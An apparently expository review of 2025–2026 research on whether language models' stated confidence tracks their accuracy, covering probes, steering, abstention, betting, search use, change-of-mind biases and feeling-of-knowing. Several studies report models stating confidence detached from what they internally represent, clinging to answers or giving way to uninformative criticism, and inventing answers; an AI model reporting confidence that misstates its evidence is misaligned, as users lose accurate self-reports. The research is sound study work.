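The stored evaluation contains different information from answer probability, but the stated confidence it produced was no better at identifying errors on the questions used in the verbal confidence experiments. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

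### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, prompting them only to solve a problem, only to rate their chance of solving it, or, in a joint prompt, to do both.

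The researchers measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at a question that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with this share, after the researchers grouped the shares into bins. The probe used activations from the end of the solving prompt, before the model had written anything, and that prompt didn't mention confidence. Another probe could use the model's activations to predict its stated confidence.

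The accuracy and confidence probes used almost perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar concluded that the model has information about its likely accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

A similarity near zero is common in a space as large as this one. Each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers, and two directions chosen at random typically have a similarity within about 1/√3584, or 0.017, of zero. Perpendicular directions can also give correlated readings. For example, if one probe reads only the first number in each activation and another reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their readings will be correlated if the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

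Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks with ten directions for each quantity instead of one. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. These checks are better evidence of separation than the angle, although a correlation of 0.40 means the two sets still share some information.

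The similarity also depends on how the directions are found. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of regression, the similarity rose as high as 0.26 for confidence-only prompts. With the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for high stated confidence partly pointed towards low accuracy. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

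That explanation goes beyond the evidence. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution. Its written reasoning therefore couldn't have affected the activations. Being told to do both tasks seems to be enough to make the directions oppose each other.

### Steering stated confidence towards accuracy

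Miao and Ungar also used steering to change the confidence the models stated. They added notes to the confidence prompt, such as an instruction to be very cautious. They then subtracted the activations that went with low ratings from those that went with high ratings on the same question. Adding or subtracting this difference, or direction, moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. A direction found with mathematics problems also worked on other subjects, and directions from base models worked on instruction-tuned ones, though the effect in Qwen was often small.

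They then used this control to improve the model's calibration. The accuracy probe first estimated the model's chance of solving a problem. If the estimate was 40%, for example, the researchers applied the steering strength that had produced an average confidence rating of 40% on other problems. They steered the model only while it rated itself. It solved the problem in a separate pass, because steering it during both tasks made its solutions worse.

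| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the new information comes from the probe. Anyone who can steer the model in this way can also read the probe's estimate directly, without averaging 50 steered ratings as Miao and Ungar did. The result shows that researchers can change stated confidence without retraining the model, but not that the model has become better at using the information it contains.

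It is also unclear what the steering direction represents. The high and low ratings of the same question came from prompts with different notes, so comparing them doesn't control for the framing of the prompt, although Miao and Ungar say it does. The direction may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem because their direction came from ratings under a single prompt.

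Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. In two models with 3 billion parameters, they selected cases where the model stated higher confidence in a wrong answer than in the right answer they substituted for it. They traced the excess confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the last position before the rating. Steering those components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. This suggests that at least some overconfidence arises when the model turns its evaluation into a rating, or shortly before.

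Confidence ratings can lose useful information even as their ECE falls. In Zhao and colleagues' other model, Llama-3.2-3B, stronger steering reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but increased the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The ratings matched accuracy better on average but were worse at predicting whether individual answers were right.

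### What a probe can't show

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could read stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect. Miao and Ungar steered the confidence direction, but they didn't test whether their accuracy direction affects the model's behavior.

A probe can also predict accuracy without detecting any self-evaluation. Miao and Ungar's probe uses activations from before the model answers, so it gives one estimate for all 50 attempts at a question and cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones. It measures how hard the question is for that model, and some of that difficulty may be obvious from the question's wording.

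Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility on Qwen2.5 models. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes became useful within the first few layers, but in 9 of 11 cases a probe at that depth did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words in the question. Probes in the best layer beat the word classifier in all 11 cases, so the deeper activations seem to contain information beyond what the word classifier uses.

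A model's activations can add very little to what the prompt already reveals about whether an answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of the activations beat the best prediction from features of the prompt by about three percentage points or less. The probe did much better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. Refusing is the model's decision, so its activations must contain that decision at some point. But whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent.

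Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early activations added little to a prediction based on difficulty across different questions, but could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Some activations therefore carry information about a particular attempt.

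A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be measuring something other than correctness. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then used it without refitting as the conversations continued. The probe's readings rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it repeated a wrong one. The probe seems to have measured whether the model would stick to an answer. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the result did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

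The angle between two probes is even harder to interpret. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for correctness on science questions, school biology and questions that invite common misconceptions. In two small models, these directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. If the directions for correctness on different tasks can be perpendicular, a right angle between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

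### Do the findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues, who study a model's stated confidence in an answer it has already given, describe that confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation. Miao and Ungar, who study a model's stated confidence that it can solve a problem it hasn't attempted, describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Confidence before and after an attempt can differ, as when a person expects to solve a problem and then notices that their solution looks wrong. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated after answering than before, although the improvement was generally modest.

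The study of error detection also suggests that the two judgements are distinct. Kumaran and colleagues fitted one probe to whether Gemma would accept its answer and another to whether it was likely to know the answer. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.007. That alone is weak evidence, but even after the researchers accounted for the second probe's estimate, the activations at the line break helped to predict whether the model would change its answer.

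The papers differ over what causes overconfidence. Miao and Ungar attribute it to models holding good information about their answers but failing to report it accurately. A model could also report its stored evaluation perfectly and still be overconfident, if that evaluation is too high. Or the evaluation might measure something other than truth, such as the model's readiness to stand by its answer, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests. None of these experiments separates the possible causes well enough to say how much each contributes.

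Most of this evidence comes from small models, because researchers need access to a model's activations and companies rarely provide it for their strongest systems. Gemma 3 27B is the largest model in which any of these studies traced stated confidence, and Miao and Ungar's detailed comparison of directions comes from a single 7-billion-parameter base model. Gemini Flash 3 is the only commercial system in these studies, and researchers examined its logits, not its activations. The results from Magistral suggest one way stronger models might differ. If a model reasons for several pages before it answers, information about its confidence could be spread across many positions, so a probe at the line break might miss much of it.

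## Does stated confidence track being right or being ready to commit?

When a model reports 90% confidence in an answer, most readers take the number as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It could instead reflect how ready the model is to commit to the answer. The two usually go together, because a well-designed model commits to answers that are probably right. Researchers therefore have to measure both on the same questions to tell them apart.

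Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the work on stored evaluations, did this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The design resembles the experiments in which rats wait for a reward. A model first answered a question. In a separate request, it saw the question and its answer again and rated its confidence, either with one of ten phrases or with a number from 0 to 100. The model had not yet been told about a later decision. In a third request, it saw the question and answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know".

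Kumaran first tested four models that answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions with four options and harder technical questions with ten. All four abstained more often when their answer was wrong. GPT-4o, for example, withheld 65% of its right answers to the factual questions and 85% of its wrong ones. Any signal that tracks correctness should therefore predict abstention to some extent, so Kumaran asked whether stated confidence predicts abstention better than its link to correctness alone would explain.

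### The decision-truth gap

The decision-truth gap is a signal's AUROC for abstention minus its AUROC for correctness. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a random answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a random one it withholds. A positive gap means the signal is better at predicting whether the model commits to an answer than whether the answer is correct.

On the factual questions, Gemma 4's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.53), but it predicted well which answers the model would withhold (0.80). The model's answer probability predicted correctness (0.66) and abstention (0.62) about equally well.

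Kumaran found the same contrast more widely. The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 conditions, which combined eight models, four sets of questions, two abstention prompts and two rating formats. The average gap for answer probability, which was available in 23 conditions, was indistinguishable from zero. The wording of the abstention prompt doesn't seem to explain the result. Removing the standard prompt's warning that some questions had no correct answer cut GPT-4o's abstention on the factual questions from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained.

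### An estimate of correctness could produce the same gap

A positive gap can appear even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 80% confidence in 50 of its answers and 60% in the other 50. It is perfectly calibrated, so 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. It commits to every answer rated 80% and withholds the rest.

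The model's confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 of them, and 1,000 are ties, which count as half each and add 500. The AUROC for correctness is 1,300 / 2,100, or 0.62, so the gap is +0.38. The ratings are an ideal estimate of correctness, and the gap appears only because the model applies a threshold to them.

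Kumaran anticipates this objection and removes the part of stated confidence that answer probability explains. A linear regression predicts each rating from the answer probability, and the remainder is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the predicted rating is 75 and the actual rating is 85, the remainder is 10. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contained a readiness to commit, the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness.

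The results matched the second pattern. The part of the phrase ratings that answer probability could not explain predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 across the eight combinations of model and question set, but predicted correctness at about chance (median 0.49). When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the part of answer probability that stated confidence could not explain still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

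However, noise can also predict abstention, which the reply doesn't account for. If two answers both have an answer probability of 70%, the model might estimate 80% for one and 60% for the other. If it uses these estimates both to state its confidence and to decide, it could commit to the first answer and withhold the second. The remainders, +10 and −10, would then predict the decision even though they are pure error. This effect can be large. If evidence and error contribute equally to the estimate, both follow a bell curve, and the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest estimates, then the error alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5.

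Kumaran also reports that the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 in several cases, meaning that right answers tended to have lower remainders, and takes this as evidence against the noisy-estimate view. The regression itself may have caused this reversal. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, subtracting the predicted ratings leaves the answers ranked in reverse order of their answer probability. This clearly happened with Gemma 4's numerical ratings on the technical questions, 98.6% of which were 100. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, so exactly reversing its ranking would give 0.20, and the remainder's AUROC was close to that, at 0.215. Kumaran treats that case as unusable, but a milder version of the problem could also affect the phrase ratings, because there are only ten phrases and many answers share one. The reversal can't explain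 why the remainder predicts abstention, because it would make that prediction worse.

The reply also depends on answer probability being a good measure of the model's evidence, which is more plausible in some cases than in others. On the factual questions, answer probability itself had decision-truth gaps of +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The remainder of GPT-4o's phrase ratings on those questions predicted abstention at only 0.54, though the remainder of its numerical ratings did so at 0.68. Kumaran also controlled for the difficulty of the factual questions, measured by how often GPT-4o got them right in 20 attempts, and the results changed little. But this control wouldn't remove an error in how the model judged a particular answer.

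The analysis shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a component that answer probability mostly lacks, and that this component doesn't help to identify right answers. It could be a readiness to commit or a persistent misjudgement of whether the answer is right. Some of it may also come from the model reading the same text twice, because the requests for a rating and for a decision both showed the model its own answer and asked it to evaluate it, whereas answer probability was measured before the answer existed.

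### Reasoning models and the state after an answer

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. The questions now included some that experts find very hard. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

Answer probability was available in seven of these combinations, and stated confidence was better at identifying right answers in four of them. On the technical questions, for instance, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness, compared with 0.54 for answer probability. Gemini's answer probability did better on the factual questions, by 0.69 to 0.64. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes one, so the probability of that answer can be close to 1 even if its reasoning went back and forth for pages. For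 the factual and technical questions, Kumaran tried to measure the probability earlier by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer, but the probabilities were usually still very high.

This makes the regression test much weaker for reasoning models. After Kumaran controlled for answer probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But if those two measures capture the evidence poorly, stated confidence would keep most of that power whether it tracks being right or being ready to commit.

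Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, where earlier work had found a stored evaluation. One probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, although the model had not yet seen any mention of abstaining. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness also depends on facts it may not know. Better evidence of a decision is that the first probe's readings fell into two clusters of roughly 84% and 16%, close to the proportions of answers the model committed to and withheld. A graded estimate of correctness needn't divide this way, though a probe fitted to separate two groups may exaggerate the distance between them.

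Kumaran then used steering to test for a causal effect. The steering direction was Gemma 4's average activations for 100 right answers with high confidence ratings minus those for 100 right answers with low ratings. Kumaran removed the part of it that overlapped with a similar direction for answer probability. Steering the model towards low confidence while it was deciding whether to answer made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the part of the answer-probability direction that didn't overlap with stated confidence also changed the model's decisions.

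Activity specific to stated confidence can therefore influence what this model does with its answer. An estimate of correctness would presumably influence that too, so steering doesn't show what the activity represents. The result comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

### Using confidence to abstain

If stated confidence is tied to commitment, it should also predict what models do in other settings. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, recorded their confidence, and then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question, which is a small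 gain for withholding more than half of its answers.

GPT-4o's answer probability predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily outside sources could answer it. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its answer probability, rescaled to match its accuracy, was about 77%. In all four models analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at identifying right answers. Kumaran later found the same pattern with separate commitment decisions.

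The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. Steering it strongly towards low confidence raised its abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, while steering it strongly towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers.

This is weaker evidence about confidence than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it only slightly preferred one, so the direction may encode a preference about abstaining as well as confidence in an answer. Also, shifting probability away from the abstention option is nearly the same as abstaining less, so the shift does little to explain why the model abstains less. Kumaran's later experiment partly avoids the first problem because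 its steering direction came from activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain.

In another test, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and confidence and the threshold influenced GPT-4o's choices about equally. But GPT-4o didn't follow the rule closely. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, yet the researchers estimated from a fitted model that it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

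With the original instructions, Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instructions and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma 3 can therefore use its confidence to follow such a rule, but whether it does depends heavily on the wording.

### Bets and searches

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found less agreement between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations where confidence should affect behaviour.

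In the first, the models bet on real forecasting questions that had opened after their training data ended. The researchers asked each model for the probability of an event, then showed it the market's probability and gave it $100 to bet. If the model's probability is 70% and the market's is 50%, the model should bet on the event. To maximise its average winnings, it should bet the full $100. To maximise the average logarithm of its wealth, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should bet a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of the $100, where p is its own probability and m is the market's. Here that fraction is 0.2 / 0.5, so it should bet $40.

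Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Nearly all the models had chosen the right side in a practice market on a fair coin, so they seemed to understand the task. Deferring to the market price doesn't easily explain the result either, because a model that moved from 70% to 60% after seeing a price of 50% should still bet on the event.

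The models might have confused the more likely outcome with the underpriced one. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it when the market prices it at 80%, but might bet on it because they expect it to happen. The coin wouldn't reveal this confusion, because both sides are equally likely. The models' choices under the two betting goals agreed about 90% of the time, so the mismatch with their stated beliefs wasn't just random.

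In the second situation, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that the researchers described as reliably correct. The researchers told them in the prompt to use it only if they were unsure. Models differ in what they count as unsure, so Pal and colleagues measured whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose. Most did, but the relationship was usually moderate. Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B's answer probability were almost unrelated to whether they searched. Some models failed to search even when their confidence was close to zero.

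In the third test, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether the model changed the answer. Models were somewhat more likely to defend answers they were confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The researchers measured confidence by answer probability and sampling agreement, so the test can't show whether models defend the answers they say they are sure of.

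Pal and colleagues also report that better calibration barely predicted more consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17. Calibration and consistency are different things, since a model could state accurate probabilities and then ignore them. But the study tested only seven models, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the correlations with calibration did.

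### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

Users complain both that models refuse to admit mistakes and that they give in as soon as anyone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues traced these complaints to two separate biases in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They measured confidence by answer probability throughout, so their results concern stated confidence only indirectly.

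The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second request also included advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this advice, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no opinion.

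Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. It disappeared when they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, so seeing an answer wasn't enough to cause it. When the task was to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't blindly copying either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models also state higher confidence in their own answers.

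The other bias is overreacting to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident, or 4 to 1 in favour of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The disagreement multiplies the odds by 3/7, to about 1.7 to 1, so the model's confidence should fall to 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as this kind of calculation requires. At that rate, confidence in the example would fall to about 37% and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

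Gemma changed its answers even in response to advice that contained no information. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, which is chance on a question with two options, its disagreement should have had no effect. But Gemma still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

The table shows how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct value, averaged over all levels of advice.

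| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out. This is why the same model can look stubborn or easily swayed depending on what it has just read. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o had both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep its first answers, but the researchers couldn't test it for the other bias because they couldn't measure its answer probabilities. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But simple deference doesn't explain the results well, because it should make models overreact to agreement too.

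### Can these findings fit together?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that models use confidence to control their behaviour, while Pal and colleagues conclude that models often act against it. Their data conflict less than their conclusions, because confidence can influence behaviour on average and still be a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular case. Answer probability was by far the best predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions, but it left most of the variation unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

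Models may also act more consistently with their confidence when the action resembles the rating. Deciding whether to show someone an answer is similar to rating it, especially when the model reads the answer both times, whereas a bet also requires comparing a probability with a price. In the search test, the model received the question in a new conversation without its earlier answer. If seeing its own answer makes a model more confident in it, this effect could have influenced both the ratings and the decisions in Kumaran's experiment but would be missing from the search test. Hiding the answer when the model decides whether to commit would test this explanation.

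The models' bets and searches count against a broad reading of Kumaran's conclusion. Ramsey treated a degree of belief as a readiness to act, so a rating that tracked commitment could still be an honest report of belief in his sense. But that readiness should also show in bets and in decisions to look something up, and in these models it often doesn't. Stated confidence may reflect something narrower, such as a readiness to stand by an answer that the model has just read as its own.

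## Do language models have anything like a feeling of knowing?

People often feel that they know an answer before they can produce it. A language model would have a functional analogue of this feeling if it judged whether it could answer before answering, based that judgement on cues that usually go with knowing, and could be wrong about what it can produce. "Functional" means that the judgement does the same job as the feeling, whether or not the model experiences anything. Most experiments on stated confidence measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so they don't test for this.

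### Asking a model whether it can answer

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, gave models a question and asked, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They measured the model's judgement as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the judgement is 0.75. They then tested how well this judgement predicted whether the model's answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.82 for the largest.

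To find where the judgement arises, Fu and colleagues corrupted the words naming the question's subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network did the most to bring the judgement back, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier work had used the same method to place factual recall about a third of the way through. The researchers conclude that the judgement is an evaluation of what the model knows, not just recall.

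That conclusion comes from comparing different models on different tasks. The late peak may also partly reflect the model preparing to write "yes" or "no". Restoring activations over the question had the most effect in the early and middle layers, while the late effect came from the tokens after the question, where the model forms its reply. Tracing yes-or-no questions that aren't about the model's knowledge would help separate these explanations.

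### Cues that raise the judgement

Fu and colleagues also added short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. They used a Qwen2.5 7B model that they had already trained to judge whether it could answer a question.

| Text before the question | Average judgement | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
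| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic raised the judgement most, although they made the answers slightly worse. Unrelated words lowered it sharply without reducing accuracy. Familiar words in a question and wrong fragments of an answer can also strengthen people's feeling of knowing.

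The model also resembled people on questions that it consistently got wrong. On the 1,149 questions where all 16 of its sampled answers were wrong, its average judgement was 0.41 when the answers were scattered and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same. But the overall correlation was only 0.24, and the most consistent group contained just 31 questions. The researchers did not compare the model with its untrained version, so their training may have created this sensitivity to cues.

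When the model reasoned before judging, its judgements became more certain, moving towards 0 or 1. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.60 when the model was given only the problem and 0.91 when it was also given its complete reasoning. But complete reasoning usually contains an answer, so the 0.91 mostly reflects confidence in a finished solution. With half of the reasoning, the AUROC rose only to 0.67.

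### Learning facts without updating the judgement

A person who learns a fact usually also gains the fragments and associations that produce a feeling of knowing it. Fu and colleagues tested whether a model's judgement of what it knows adjusts in the same way. They trained seven models on new facts, which raised the accuracy of all seven by between 2 and 12 percentage points. But in six of them the judgement became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, usually by a small amount. The AUROC, which measures this separation and is 0.5 at chance, fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in Qwen2.5 3B. It fell by 0.042 or less in the other five models, two of which had started near chance.

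The damage was more serious in the main experiment, where ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions reduced Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC on new questions from 0.69 to 0.52. The model began judging almost every question answerable. Its accuracy on new questions also fell, from 67.2% to 54.6%, so the damage was not limited to its self-judgement. Repeat runs with somewhat different settings gave an average AUROC of 0.63, which suggests that the size of the damage depends on the details of the training.

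Fu and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages. The first is a gentler way of teaching the facts. The model writes its own replies, and the researchers replace only the wrong answers. If a reply names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, they change the name to "Jane Austen" and train the model only on that name.

During this training they save several copies of the model, then train a separate set of weights to predict which questions each copy can answer. An early copy may fail a question that a later one gets right, so memorising one label per question isn't enough to predict correctly for every copy.

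The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training favours those that earn more reward. The model reasons briefly, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It gains 2 points for a correct answer to a question it should be able to answer and loses 2 for a wrong answer to one it should have declined. It loses 1 point for declining an answerable question and gains half a point for a good explanation when it declines an unanswerable one.

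The table shows the results on new questions. The false "yes" rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that the model had judged answerable, and the false "no" rate is the share of correctly answered questions that it had judged unanswerable.

| Stage | Answers right | AUROC | False "yes" | False "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After learning facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
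| After training the judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Training the judgement produced most of the improvement. The final model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, so the remedy's main advantage is keeping the judgement useful when the model's knowledge changes.

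The judgement also needs retraining as the model learns new facts. When the researchers taught the model three batches of facts but trained the judgement weights only after the first, the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining the weights after each batch kept it at about 0.80. Training did not improve the judgements of two older LLaMA-2 models, which stayed at chance even though the models learned the answers.

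### Facts that a model stores but can't produce

A feeling of knowing is useful because people often can't recall things they would recognise. Models have a similar gap between the facts they store and the facts they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two that follow the article's order and two that reverse it. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

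The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first. The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would appear to store 99.5% of the facts but know only 75%. Results for the same fact are surely related, so the effect is smaller than this.

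Other results are harder to attribute to the definitions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the direction of the article and 74% when they reversed it. In a multiple-choice test, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they struggled to produce. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

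Hearing the beginning of a word often helps people recall it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a similar cue on 16 models, giving them the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The cue also gives away information. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared each correct start with a wrong start of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely, such as "L" for London. The four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This suggests that the models had some knowledge of the answer, but rarely enough to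 find it without the cue. They were usually more confident when continuing the wrong start they had chosen themselves than when continuing the correct one.

Hart asked people whether they would recognise an answer they had failed to recall. Neither study asked models this question. Fu and colleagues collected judgements but compared them with the model's own answers, not with later recognition. Asking for a judgement after each failed recall and then giving a multiple-choice test would come much closer to Hart's experiment.

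Even a positive result wouldn't show that the mechanism is the same in models as in people. Psychologists usually explain a tip-of-the-tongue state as a failure to retrieve a word's form after selecting its meaning. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, notes that language models have no separate stage for retrieving word forms. The study found information about an object's name inside three small models after they read a description of the object, but results were mixed on whether the models' internal states differed when they failed to name it. None of these experiments provides evidence about whether a model experiences anything when it fails to recall a word.

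### Familiar names and invented answers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resembles the human use of familiarity. Their study, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread series on the internals of models, traced what determines whether the model answers a question. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts.

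Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the familiarity features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

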